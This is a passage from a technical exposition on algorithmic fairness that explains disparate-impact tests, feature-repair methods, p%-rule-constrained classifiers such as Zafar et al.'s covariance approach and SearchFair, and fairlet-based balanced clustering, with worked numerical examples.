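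|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 0.94 |
| 8% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.50 |

Feldman and colleagues noticed that the bound becomes useless as $\beta$ approaches zero. They suggested that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them, which would lower the minority's selection rate. But this would usually make the disparity easier to detect. If the employer in the hiring example interviewed 2,000 people from group B instead of 200 and still hired 60, the ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 and the balanced error rate from 0.40 to 0.265. Disparity is hard to detect when a decision selects few people from either group.

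The certificate also assumes that Bob has found the best possible predictor. In practice, he trains one and hopes that no other does much better. In the researchers' experiments, which used a linear method for this step, the test wrongly certified only a few data sets, all very close to the threshold. A better predictor makes the test more sensitive, so improvements in machine learning help the auditor.

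### Repairing one feature

When data fail the test, Alice can ask for a repaired version. The repair changes the features and leaves the labels alone. For a single numerical feature it has three steps:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group, such as the 90th percentile.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group, and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
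3. Give the person that value in place of their own.

The values from step 2 form a *median distribution*, which all groups share after the repair. Of all the distributions they could share, it has the smallest total Wasserstein distance from the groups' original distributions, so the repair moves the data as little as possible.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the method with invented SAT scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The median distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. (They call this the 95th percentile, but on a bell curve it is nearer the 98th.) After the repair, any cut-off selects equal shares of women and men, and candidates keep their order within each group.

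Comparisons between the groups, however, change a great deal. A woman and a man who both scored 500 receive repaired scores of about 438 and 625. Selecting everyone with a repaired score above 550 is the same as requiring original scores above 650 from women and 450 from men, and Title VII forbids such separate cut-offs on employment tests. The researchers compare their method to a 1997 Texas law that admitted the top tenth of every high-school class to the state university. That law also ranked people within groups, but it used schools, which correlate with race, rather than race itself.

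### Partial repair

A full repair can remove information that a classifier needs, so Feldman and colleagues let the user choose an amount of repair $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Their *geometric* repair moves each value that fraction of the way to its repaired value:

$$\text{new value} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{original} + \lambda \times \text{fully repaired}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the man with 500 gets 562.5 and the woman with 750 gets 687.5. A *combinatorial* version moves people part of the way in rank and uses only values that already occur in the data, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. The two versions performed about equally well in the paper's experiments.

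Moving the groups closer together does not necessarily make them harder to tell apart. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, one group's scores are spread evenly between 2 and 3 and the other's between −3 and −2. After an 80% geometric repair, they lie between 0 and 1 and between −1 and 0. The sign of the score still identifies the group, so the balanced error rate is still zero.

Their alternative, *random repair*, gives each person the fully repaired value with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise keeps the original. The total variation distance is then at most $1-\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.8$ no predictor can have a balanced error rate below 0.40, even in the example above. On income data, a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) needed a random repair of 0.3 or a geometric repair of 0.55 to reach the 80% level. Its error rate was slightly lower with random repair,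 at 20.7% against 21.4%. The disadvantage of random repair is that two identical people from the same group can receive different scores by chance.

### Results on three data sets

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on three data sets, all of which had ratios below 0.8 before repair. They defined *utility* as 1 minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label, so a utility of 50% is no better than chance.

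| Data set | People | Sensitive attribute | Label | Utility before repair | Utility after full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Sex | Income above \$50,000 | about 74% | about 72% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Age, split at 25 | Good or bad credit risk | about 72% | about 50% |

The repair raised the ratio above 0.8 in every case. It reduced accuracy only slightly on Adult Income, but the fully repaired German Credit data were no more useful for prediction than choosing borrowers at random, which would also have achieved parity. The researchers suspected that the data set was the cause, since other fairness methods also lost accuracy on it.

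The remaining data set covers 118 firefighters who took the promotion exams at issue in the *Ricci* litigation. It contains no record of who did the job well, so the researchers treated a combined score of at least 70% on the original exam as the correct answer. Utility therefore starts at 100%. Its decline as the repair increases shows how much the list of successful candidates changes, not whether the department would get worse officers.

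For any given level of fairness on the Adult and German data, some partial repair gave better accuracy than three earlier methods. Part of that advantage may come from the researchers' logistic regression rather than the repair. Even on the unrepaired data, their model was fairer and more accurate than the version in the earlier work, possibly because they weighted the two classes equally.

They also repaired the Adult data for race and sex together, treating each combination as a group. This reduced utility about as much as repairing for race or sex alone, whichever reduced it more. Their fairness score for this test averaged the ratios for white women, non-white women and non-white men, each compared with white men, so a good average could hide a poor ratio for one group.

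The repair does not change the labels, so its effect appears only in a classifier's predictions. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compared four methods by calculating the ratio on the training labels. On Adult Income, the ratio was 0.36 before and after the repair. Reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label, raised it to 1.

### What repairing features one at a time leaves behind

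Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately. Each repaired feature is then independent of the group, but the features together may not be. Suppose applicants take a written and an oral test and score either 60 or 80 on each.

| Written, oral | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 50% | 0% |
| 80, 60 | 0% | 50% |
| 60, 80 | 0% | 50% |
| 60, 60 | 50% | 0% |

On each test, half of each group scores 80, so the distributions already match and the repair changes nothing. Yet an employer that requires a total of 150 across the two tests selects half of group A and nobody from group B. The two results together identify everyone's group perfectly, but a predictor that only compares the total with a cut-off cannot get a balanced error rate below 0.25. Bob can therefore underestimate the problem if his predictor is too simple.

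Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, solve this by repairing the features one at a time. They adjust the first feature for the group, the second for the group and the adjusted first feature, and so on. In the example, the method leaves the written marks unchanged. Given the written mark and the group, the oral mark adds no information, so the method replaces it with a random draw. All four combinations then occur equally often in both groups.

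Johndrow and Lum also use random draws to repair yes/no features, which have too few distinct values for the ranking method to work. In the sports club example, 720 of the 800 people in group A and 20 of the 200 in group B are members, which is 74% of all applicants. To give each group that share, the method would on average change 128 randomly chosen members in group A to non-members and 128 non-members in group B to members. The repaired column no longer records who actually belongs to the club. To limit the effect of chance on any one person, they average the predictions from 50 separately repaired data sets.

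In a simulation with 10,000 cases, repairing two features separately left one group with a much longer tail of high predictions, while the chained repair made the two groups' predictions nearly identical. A second test used records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested within two years. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested had a higher score than one who was not, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 after the repair.

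After the repair, the share of people wrongly predicted to be re-arrested, among those who were not, fell from 24% to 18% for Black defendants and rose from 13% to 22% for white defendants. Johndrow and Lum argue that parity is justified here because police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, which makes arrests a biased measure of offending. Someone who trusted the arrest data would object to the increase in false positives among white defendants, although the model's accuracy for white defendants stayed at 68%. The method also requires a good statistical model for every step in the chain, and its inventors advise against automating the work of building these models.

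### Moving all the features together

del Barrio and colleagues repair all the features in one step. They use *optimal transport*, the mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance. Each person becomes a point with one coordinate per feature, and the method matches points in the two groups so that the squared distances between partners are as small as possible overall. It then moves both partners to a point between them. The resulting shared distribution is a *Wasserstein barycentre*, a kind of average of the two groups' distributions. If the chance of a positive label changes only gradually with the features, the extra error caused by the repair cannot exceed a limit that depends on how far the points move, which is an argument for moving them as little as possible.

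The groups usually differ in size, so a person may have several partners. One method gives each person a single averaged position, and another splits each person into several weighted copies. Both methods were tested on five numerical features from the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a logistic regression as the classifier.

| Repair | Errors | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 |
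| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 |
| All together, one position per person | 21.8% | 0.94 |
| All together, several copies per person | 20.8% | 1.00 |

The copies give exact parity with hardly any extra errors, but they are awkward to use because a classifier may accept one copy of an applicant and reject another, while an employer has to make a single decision about each applicant. The separate repairs also did fairly well on these data. The 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.84 to 1.04, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

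Finding the barycentre becomes slow with many features and large data sets. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, approach it gradually, using small samples from each group. On Adult Income, their method raised the ratio for sex from 0.51 to about 0.99, while accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.2%. NormFlow, a neural-network method, kept accuracy at 80.6% but left the ratio at 0.68, which still fails the 80%-rule. The loss of accuracy was much larger when they predicted a number, the crime rate in American communities. There, their repair eliminated the gap in average predictions by race but doubled the mean squared error. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compared newer methods on the same kind of task and found that most improved fairness.

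*CausalPre* (2025) also reduces the work, by dividing the features into small sets of closely related ones and estimating each set's distribution separately. This keeps the strongest relationships, but a dependence between features that never share a set could remain after the repair, as in the example of the two tests.

Joint repair also requires a measure of distance between people. If one feature is age in years and another is income in dollars, the units affect who counts as similar to whom. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of transport methods, along with sensitivity to outliers and poor behaviour when one group is much smaller than the other. It instead proposes matching the groups' predictions at a limited number of points in the distribution.

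### Repairing less, and repairing new data

A repair can preserve more information if it accepts differences that a legitimate factor explains. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) requires the features to be independent of the sensitive attribute only among people with the same value of some unprotected attribute. This is the data-repair version of conditional statistical parity, and it raises the same dispute over which factors are legitimate. It also divides the data into smaller cells, some of which may contain too few people to repair reliably. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes a simpler option, which is to keep only features that are already jointly independent of the group, though in many data sets few features would qualify.

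The matching covers only people in the original data, so a lender needs a way to repair new applicants' records. Repeating the calculation takes time that grows with the cube of the number of people. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, instead fit a smooth function to the movements already calculated and apply it to newcomers, a method they tested on the German credit data. It assumes that new applicants resemble the old ones, so a change in who applies could bring the disparity back.

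All of these repairs normally require each new person's group, because they adjust the same raw score by different amounts in different groups. Many organisations do not record group membership. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) therefore designs the repair on a small research data set that includes the sensitive attribute, then applies it to a much larger archive in which the attribute may be missing.

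## Training a classifier to satisfy the p%-rule

Data repair does not change the learning algorithm, so nobody knows in advance how accurate the resulting classifier will be or how close it will come to parity. Zafar and colleagues instead built the p%-rule into the training. They wanted a classifier that satisfies the rule for a chosen p, loses as little accuracy as possible, and makes decisions without using an applicant's group.

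### Why the rule is hard to optimise

A *linear* classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and selects everyone whose total is above zero. People whose total is zero lie on the *decision boundary*. The total serves as a person's *signed distance* from the boundary, positive on the selected side and negative on the other.

Training searches for the weights that give the smallest *loss*, a measure of how badly the classifier fits the labels. Logistic regression turns a signed distance $d$ into the probability of a positive label, $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Each person's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Someone with a positive label adds 0.13 to the loss at a distance of 2, and 2.13 at a distance of −2. The total loss is *convex*, meaning that its plot against the weights is bowl-shaped, so a program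 that always moves downhill ends up at the bottom.

The impact ratio does not have this shape. Group B in the hiring example has 200 applicants, so its selection rate can change only in steps of half a percentage point. A change in the weights has no effect on the ratio unless it moves an applicant across the boundary, so until then the program has no information about which direction would improve the ratio.

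The p%-rule is also non-convex. In the earlier example, the four people in group A have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the four in group B have scores of 0, 2, 3 and 5. A threshold of −1 selects everyone, and a threshold of 1.5 selects three people from each group, so both satisfy the 100%-rule. The threshold halfway between them, 0.25, selects all of group A but three-quarters of group B, which fails the 80%-rule. The acceptable thresholds therefore lie in separate intervals, and a program that starts in one may never reach a better classifier in another.

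### Covariance as a substitute

Zafar and colleagues replaced the ratio with the *decision boundary covariance*, which measures whether membership of a group goes together with a high signed distance:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar{z})\, d_\theta(x_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $d_\theta(x_i)$ is person $i$'s signed distance. The sensitive attribute $z_i$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and $\bar{z}$ is its average. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

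$$\text{Cov} = (\text{share in A}) \times (\text{share in B}) \times (\text{average distance in A} - \text{average distance in B}).$$

In the hiring example, the first two factors are 0.8 and 0.2, so the covariance is 0.16 times the gap between the groups' average distances. Limiting the covariance therefore limits that gap.

*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint differently. A selection rate counts each person as 0 or 1, depending on their side of the decision boundary. If a linear function replaces this step function, each person counts in proportion to their distance from the boundary, and the difference between selection rates becomes a difference between average distances. Someone at a distance of 10 then has ten times the influence of someone at a distance of 1, although the classifier selects both.

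The benefit is that for a linear classifier the covariance changes smoothly with the weights, and a standard program can handle a limit on it. Zafar and colleagues used it in two ways. The first asks for the best fit to the labels under a fairness limit $c$:

$$\text{minimise } L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -c \leq \text{Cov} \leq c.$$

$L(\theta)$ is the total loss. Lowering $c$ towards zero usually brings the selection rates closer together and raises the loss. The second problem reverses the roles and asks for the smallest disparity under an accuracy limit:

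$$\text{minimise } |\text{Cov}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \leq (1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*).$$

$L(\theta^*)$ is the loss of the best unconstrained classifier, and $\gamma$ is the fraction by which the user will let the loss increase. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss may rise by up to a tenth. A variant limits each person's loss separately, which can stop the program from rejecting particular people whom the unconstrained classifier would have selected.

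Both problems use the sensitive attribute only during training. Zafar and colleagues say their classifiers therefore avoid disparate treatment, a term their 2019 journal version limits to explicit use of the attribute in decisions. A programmer still uses people's group membership to choose the classifier's weights.

Zafar and colleagues offer the second problem as a model of business necessity, which they take to mean that an employer may cause some disparate impact to meet its performance needs but must cause as little as possible. This is closer to the search for a less discriminatory alternative than to the employer's defence. The accuracy limit is based only on agreement with the labels, which may not reflect how well people do the job. The employer also picks $\gamma$. Zafar and colleagues suggest that $\gamma = 0$ gives the most fairness available without losing accuracy, but logistic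 regression usually has a single best set of weights, so $\gamma = 0$ usually returns the original classifier.

### Results on invented and real data

In a first test, Zafar and colleagues generated data for 4,000 fictional people, each with two features, and gave half of the people positive labels. They made two versions of the data, which differed in how strongly the sensitive attribute correlated with the label. The 2019 version of the paper gives the results for logistic regression.

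| Link between group and label | Limit on covariance | Accuracy | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 87% | 33% and 74% |
| Weaker | Loose | 82% | 44% and 62% |
| Weaker | Tight | 74% | 50% and 51% |
| Stronger | None | 87% | 21% and 87% |
| Stronger | Loose | 71% | 38% and 62% |
| Stronger | Tight | 60% | 47% and 46% |

The constraint rotated the decision boundary away from the direction in which the groups differed. When group membership and the label were closely linked, a classifier near parity was only ten percentage points more accurate than random guessing.

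The real data came from two standard data sets. Adult Income, which Feldman and colleagues also used, covered 45,222 people here, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Bank Marketing records whether each of 41,188 bank clients signed up for a term deposit, and its sensitive attribute was whether the client was between 25 and 60 years old. The researchers trained on 70% of each data set, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

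| Data set | Group | Base rate | Selection rate, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women | 11% | 8% |
| Adult | Men | 31% | 26% |
| Bank | Aged 25 to 60 | 10% | 6% |
| Bank | Younger or older | 34% | 25% |

The ordinary classifier, a logistic regression, was right 84.6% of the time on Adult and 91.1% on Bank. Its impact ratios were about 0.3 and 0.24.

Zafar and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. *Preferential sampling* trains an ordinary classifier, moves or duplicates people in the training data until the selection rates match, and then trains again. It performed worst and never satisfied the 80%-rule on the test data. *Regularised logistic regression* adds a penalty to the loss when the decisions carry information about the group. It did slightly worse than the covariance method on Adult and slightly better on Bank, but it requires each new person's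 group as an input.

The covariance method reached near-parity with what its inventors call a small loss of accuracy. The Bank data is a weak test of this because only 11% of clients signed up. A program that predicts "no" for everyone is right 89% of the time, and the ordinary classifier was little more than two points better, so losing that whole advantage would still be a small drop in accuracy.

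On Adult, all the methods moved men out of the positive class and women into it, but on Bank they only moved younger and older clients out. Group sizes help explain the difference. A classifier can satisfy the p%-rule by raising the lower selection rate or by lowering the higher one. On Bank, clients aged 25 to 60 make up 95% of the data, so raising their rate from 6% to 25% would add about 7,400 people, most of whom would probably not sign up. Lowering the other group's rate from 25% to 6% removes fewer than 400.

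Zafar and colleagues motivated their second problem by arguing that the bank would rather find new customers than lose existing ones. With a limit on total loss, the program removed younger and older clients from its selections and added clients aged 25 to 60. When they also required it to keep every younger or older client the ordinary classifier had selected, it added people from both groups and was less accurate at the same ratio. It is unclear whether anyone was better off, since a positive prediction means only that the client is likely to buy a deposit.

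### Zero covariance without parity

The covariance and the ratio can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two groups of four people have these signed distances, and the classifier selects everyone above zero.

| | Signed distances | Average | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 25% |
| Group B | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% |

The averages are equal, so the covariance is zero and the classifier meets the strictest possible limit. Its impact ratio is one third.

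A classifier can also satisfy the 100%-rule without having a covariance near zero. If group A's distances are 1 and −1 and group B's are 10 and −1, the classifier selects half of each group and satisfies the rule. The average distances are 0 and 4.5, and with groups of equal size the covariance is 1.125 in absolute value. This contradicts a remark in the 2017 paper that a classifier satisfying the 100%-rule will have a covariance of approximately zero if the training set is large enough. Enlarging the training set to a million copies of these four people would not change the covariance.

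The 2019 version repeats the remark but concedes that zero covariance does not guarantee parity. In its example, one woman at a distance of 5 cancels out five women at −1, which makes the covariance zero even though the classifier selects 17% of women and 50% of men. Zafar and colleagues call the woman an outlier and suggest removing such points before training. But the problem can also arise without outliers. If the distances in both groups are normally distributed with a mean of −1, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the classifier selects 16% of the first group and 31% of the second, a ratio of about 0.5.

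Equal averages guarantee parity if the two groups' distances have distributions of the same shape and spread. Real data may come close to this, and on the Adult and Bank datasets a lower covariance went with a higher ratio. Zafar and colleagues found this relationship by experiment and had no formula for converting a limit on covariance into a value of $p$, so a programmer who wants to satisfy the 80%-rule has to train classifiers with several limits and calculate the ratio for each.

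### Too Relaxed to Be Fair

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined several substitutes of this kind, which they call *relaxations*. They proved that the covariance does not depend on the constant in the classifier's total. Adding the same number to everyone's distance leaves the gap between the two groups' averages unchanged, but it can move many people across the boundary. In the table of four against four, adding 2 to every distance changes the selection rates to 100% and 75%, which raises the ratio from one third to 0.75. Subtracting 2 instead changes the rates to 25% and 0%, which lowers the ratio to zero. The covariance is zero in all three cases.

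This problem is worse with flexible classifiers, because a curved boundary can change the scores of a few people without much effect on the rest. Suppose each group has 100 people, all at a distance of 1 or −1 from the boundary, with 50 selected from group A and 30 from group B. The average distances are 0 and −0.4. If the program moves one selected member of group B from 1 to 41, group B's average rises to 0 and the covariance falls to zero, although no decision has changed.

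Lohaus and colleagues measured the effect on six data sets. They trained classifiers with straight and curved boundaries, requiring a relaxed score of zero. For four of the data sets, the table shows the difference between the groups' selection rates on new data, in percentage points. CelebA contains descriptions of celebrity photographs. The classifier predicts whether the person is smiling, and the sensitive attribute is sex. The Dutch census data cover income and sex, and the Communities data cover violent crime and the racial make-up of American communities.

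| Data set | Boundary | No constraint | Covariance constraint | SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Straight | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| CelebA | Curved | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Adult | Straight | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | Curved | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Dutch census | Straight | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Dutch census | Curved | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| Communities | Straight | 65 | 15 | 1 |
| Communities | Curved | 67 | 45 | 2 |

On the Adult dataset with a curved boundary, the constraint reduced the relaxed score from 0.52 to 0.02 but reduced the real gap only from 21 points to 20. CelebA is the strongest evidence against the covariance method because the constraint failed there even with a straight boundary.

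The researchers' own method, *SearchFair*, adds a smooth fairness term to the loss and varies its weight. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap in selection rates changes continuously with this weight, so if one weight favours group A and another favours group B, some weight in between must give parity. The method looks for that weight by repeatedly halving the interval and checking the actual selection rates at each step. The fairness term can be a crude relaxation because it is used only to generate candidate classifiers.

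The theorem guarantees parity but not accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair was wrong 24% of the time with either kind of boundary, no better than a classifier that gives everyone the same answer. The covariance method's zero for the straight boundary has the same explanation. On Communities, SearchFair's error rate was 32% or 33%, against 34% for a constant answer. SearchFair did much better on CelebA, where its error rate rose by two or three percentage points, and on the Dutch census, where it rose by four.

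Zafar and colleagues found no such collapse on Adult. Lohaus and colleagues left out four of the features, including capital gains, and used a different loss, which may explain some of the difference. But *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports a similar tendency, in which the covariance-type substitute pushes the weights close to zero and the classifier barely distinguishes between people.

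Careful tuning can often make the relaxations work. When Lohaus and colleagues chose the other training settings partly for their measured fairness, the covariance method matched SearchFair on most of the data sets, though it still failed on CelebA with a straight boundary. They objected that this made it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings had produced the result. For an employer that only needs a classifier with an acceptable ratio, the cause matters less than measuring the ratio before using the classifier.

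### Working with the selection rates themselves

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* constrains the actual selection rates by turning the problem into a series of ordinary training tasks. Parity and the 80%-rule can both be written as linear inequalities on these rates. The method alternates between two steps. The first raises the penalty on whichever inequality the current rates violate most. The second trains a classifier using a separate loss for selecting and for rejecting each person, adjusted for the penalties. If too few members of group B are selected, the adjustment lowers the loss for selecting them. After many rounds, the method produces a random mixture of the trained classifiers. For example, if one classifier selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and another selects 40% and 44%, using the first for a randomly chosen sixth of applicants and the second for the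 rest gives both groups a rate of 41.7%. The mixture has the lowest error on the training data that the inequalities allow, to within a chosen tolerance, provided that each training task finds its best classifier. The method works with any kind of classifier and does not need to know a new applicant's group. Its drawback is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions by chance.

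Adjusting the classifier after training, or *post-processing*, is simpler. A programmer trains an ordinary classifier and then gives each group its own cut-off, choosing the cut-offs that produce the fewest mistakes while equalising the selection rates. In the hiring example with 460 jobs, the programmer would take the 368 highest scorers from group A and the 92 highest from group B. The method needs no retraining, and because it uses one score per person, it works better with small groups than a constraint involving every feature. However, it requires knowing each applicant's group, and it uses separate cut-offs, which Title VII forbids for employment tests. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* adds that adjusting a finished classifier does not always produce the most accurate fair classifier.

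In the 2019 experiments by Zafar and colleagues, post-processing gave the best combination of accuracy and parity. But it used information that the covariance method lacked, so they repeated the comparison on the Adult dataset with sex included as an ordinary feature.

| Method, with sex available | Accuracy | Difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | 83.9% | 9 points |
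| Separate cut-offs, aiming for parity | 82.8% | 1 point |
| Separate cut-offs, allowing a larger gap | 84.0% | 7 points |

The two methods are almost equally accurate at similar levels of disparity. Most of post-processing's advantage therefore seems to come from knowing each person's group. The covariance constraint still left a nine-point gap, whereas separate cut-offs nearly eliminated it.

Recent work has not settled which approach is best. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, concludes that methods applied during training typically give the best trade-off, because they optimise accuracy and fairness together, and recommends post-processing for systems already in use. This general judgement is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) carefully compares methods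 on COMPAS and American income data, with 50 random repetitions and an unattainable ideal classifier as a benchmark. But the rival methods are all forms of post-processing, and the aim is to satisfy parity and several error-rate conditions at once. A fair comparison of the approaches would have to give every method the same information about applicants' groups.

An evaluation would also have to measure the selection rates on new people. *Fair and Accurate Regression* found that limiting the actual difference in selection rates during training can leave many people almost exactly on the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier selects 40 of 100 people in each group, but ten of those selected from group B are only just above the boundary. If slightly different data push those ten below it, group B's rate falls to 30% and the ratio of the two rates falls from 1 to 0.75. The covariance is less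 vulnerable to this because it takes account of how far people are from the boundary as well as which side they are on. However, this also lets a few extreme scores hide a disparity in selection rates.

All these methods use labels to decide which classifier is most accurate. Zafar and colleagues suggested extending their constraints to unsupervised tasks, but left that for future work.

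## Clustering with a required balance of groups

In 2017, Chierichetti and colleagues extended the p%-rule to clustering. Clustering produces no selection rates, so they looked instead at the mix of groups in each cluster.

### Two ways to measure a clustering

A clustering algorithm starts with a set of points and a distance between every two of them. If the points are people, their coordinates might be age and income. The user picks a number $k$, and the algorithm divides the points into $k$ clusters and chooses one point in each as its centre. Write $c(x)$ for the centre of the cluster that contains $x$, and $d$ for distance. The two costs that Chierichetti and colleagues studied are

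$$\text{k-center: } \max_x d(x, c(x)), \qquad \text{k-median: } \sum_x d(x, c(x)).$$

A city placing $k$ fire stations would use k-center to minimize the longest distance from any house to its nearest station, and k-median to minimize the average distance. A single remote house can determine the longest distance but has little effect on the average.

Finding the optimal clustering is NP-hard for both k-center and k-median, so no fast exact algorithm is known. Researchers therefore use algorithms with a guaranteed *approximation factor*. A factor of 2 means that the objective value is never more than twice the optimum. For k-center, a greedy algorithm achieves a factor of 2 by repeatedly choosing the point farthest from its nearest existing centre as a new centre. For k-median, the best factor known in 2017 was $1+\sqrt{3}+\varepsilon$, or about 2.73, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily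 small.

### From disparate impact to balance

Chierichetti and colleagues interpreted disparate impact as requiring every cluster to contain the groups in approximately equal numbers. Their main reason was that an unbalanced cluster can act as a proxy for group membership when cluster membership is added to the data as a feature.

*Tight Approximations for Pairwise Fair Clustering via Scalar Repair on Tree Embeddings* (Vakilian, 2026) gives a more direct reason for requiring balance. Organisations often apply one decision to a whole cluster, such as a special offer to a segment of customers. An algorithm that ignores groups often produces clusters made up almost entirely of one group, because people in the same group tend to be close together.

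Both reasons depend on what happens after the clustering. A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked for a more explicit example of how balanced clusters would be useful in practice. *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings* (Bercea, Groß and colleagues, 2018) gives one. A city assigning children to schools wants to keep the longest journey short, but it also wants roughly as many girls as boys in each school, so the mix in each cluster is itself a goal.

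To define the requirement, Chierichetti and colleagues coloured each point red or blue according to its group. The *balance* of a cluster is

$$\text{balance} = \min\left(\frac{\text{red}}{\text{blue}},\ \frac{\text{blue}}{\text{red}}\right).$$

The formula has the same form as the p%-rule, but it uses counts instead of selection rates. A cluster with equal numbers of red and blue points has a balance of 1, and a cluster of one colour has a balance of 0. The balance of a clustering is the lowest balance among its clusters. If one cluster has 30 red and 20 blue points and another has 10 red and 40 blue, the clustering has a balance of 10/40, or 0.25.

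No clustering can be better balanced than the data. If every cluster contains at least half as many blue points as red ones, adding up the clusters shows that the data do too, and the same holds with the colours swapped. It may even be impossible to match the balance of the data with more than one cluster. Bercea and colleagues give the example of 49 red and 51 blue points, which cannot be divided into smaller sets with exactly that ratio. The user has to accept a lower balance or put all the points in one cluster.

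### Four points on a line

Suppose there are red points at 0 and 1 and blue points at 10 and 11, and the user wants two clusters.

| Clusters | Balance | k-center cost | k-median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| {0, 11} and {1, 10} | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| All four in one cluster | 1 | 10 | 20 |

An algorithm that ignores colour picks the top row, which has a k-center cost of 1 and two single-colour clusters. The best clustering with perfect balance has a cost of 10. A lower required balance doesn't reduce this cost, because every other way of making two clusters leaves one of them with a single colour. The last row puts all four points in one cluster, and its cost is no higher than that of two balanced pairs, so dividing the points into balanced pairs doesn't bring them any closer to their cluster centers.

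In ordinary clustering, every point belongs with its nearest centre, so a list of centres is enough to describe the result. The centres are not enough when the clusters have to be balanced. For example, the clusters {0, 10} and {1, 11} could have centres at 0 and 1. The blue point at 10 is closer to the centre at 1, but it has to join the centre at 0 because the red point at 0 would otherwise be alone. Any other two centres for these clusters would also leave at least one point closer to the other cluster's centre. A balanced clustering therefore needs an explicit list of each point's cluster, which the program can only produce if it knows each point's colour.

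Bercea and colleagues proved that even when the centres are fixed, as existing schools would be, it is NP-hard to find a balanced assignment in which the longest distance from a point to its centre is guaranteed to be less than three times the optimum.

The extra cost of balance is called the *price of fairness*, which *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (2023) defines as the cost with the constraint divided by the cost without it. Chierichetti and colleagues use the inverse ratio. Under the 2023 definition, the price in the example is 10 for the k-center cost. The price has no upper limit. If the blue points move to 1,000 and 1,001, the single-colour clusters still cost 1 but the balanced ones cost 1,000. For this reason, in *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* (2021), Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues let the user set the highest acceptable cost, and the algorithm makes representation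 as equal as it can within that limit. With a k-center limit of 5, the original four points would stay in single-colour clusters, since any cluster with both colours costs at least 9.

### Fairlets

Chierichetti and colleagues found a way to keep using ordinary clustering algorithms. It has three steps:

1. Divide the points into *fairlets*, small sets that already have the required balance, and choose one point in each as its centre.
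2. Give only the fairlet centres to an ordinary clustering algorithm, which can ignore colour. For k-median, count each centre once for every point in its fairlet.
3. Put every point into the cluster that its fairlet's centre joined.

The method works because any union of balanced sets is also balanced. If each fairlet has at most twice as many points of one colour as of the other, so does any union of fairlets. A union can also be better balanced than its parts. For example, merging a fairlet of two red points and one blue with a fairlet of one red and two blue gives three points of each colour.

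Suppose the red points are at 0, 4, 20 and 24, the blue points are at 1, 5, 21 and 25, and the user wants two perfectly balanced clusters. The fairlets are {0, 1}, {4, 5}, {20, 21} and {24, 25}, and the red points can serve as their centres. An ordinary clustering algorithm groups the centres into {0, 4} and {20, 24}. Replacing each centre with the points in its fairlet gives {0, 1, 4, 5} and {20, 21, 24, 25}, each with two points of each colour.

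The fairlets are obvious in this example, but in general the hard part is finding good ones. A program that paired 0 with 25 would still produce balanced clusters, but they would be far too spread out.

When the two colours are equally common and the user wants perfect balance, every fairlet is a pair, and finding fairlets becomes a *matching* problem, in which the program pairs each red point with its own blue point. For k-median, the program finds the matching with the smallest total distance, which standard algorithms do quickly. For k-center, it finds the matching that minimizes the largest distance within any pair. To do this, it picks a limit $\tau$, allows only pairs at most $\tau$ apart, and checks whether every point can still be paired. If so, it tries a smaller limit, and if not, a larger one.

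### Unequal groups

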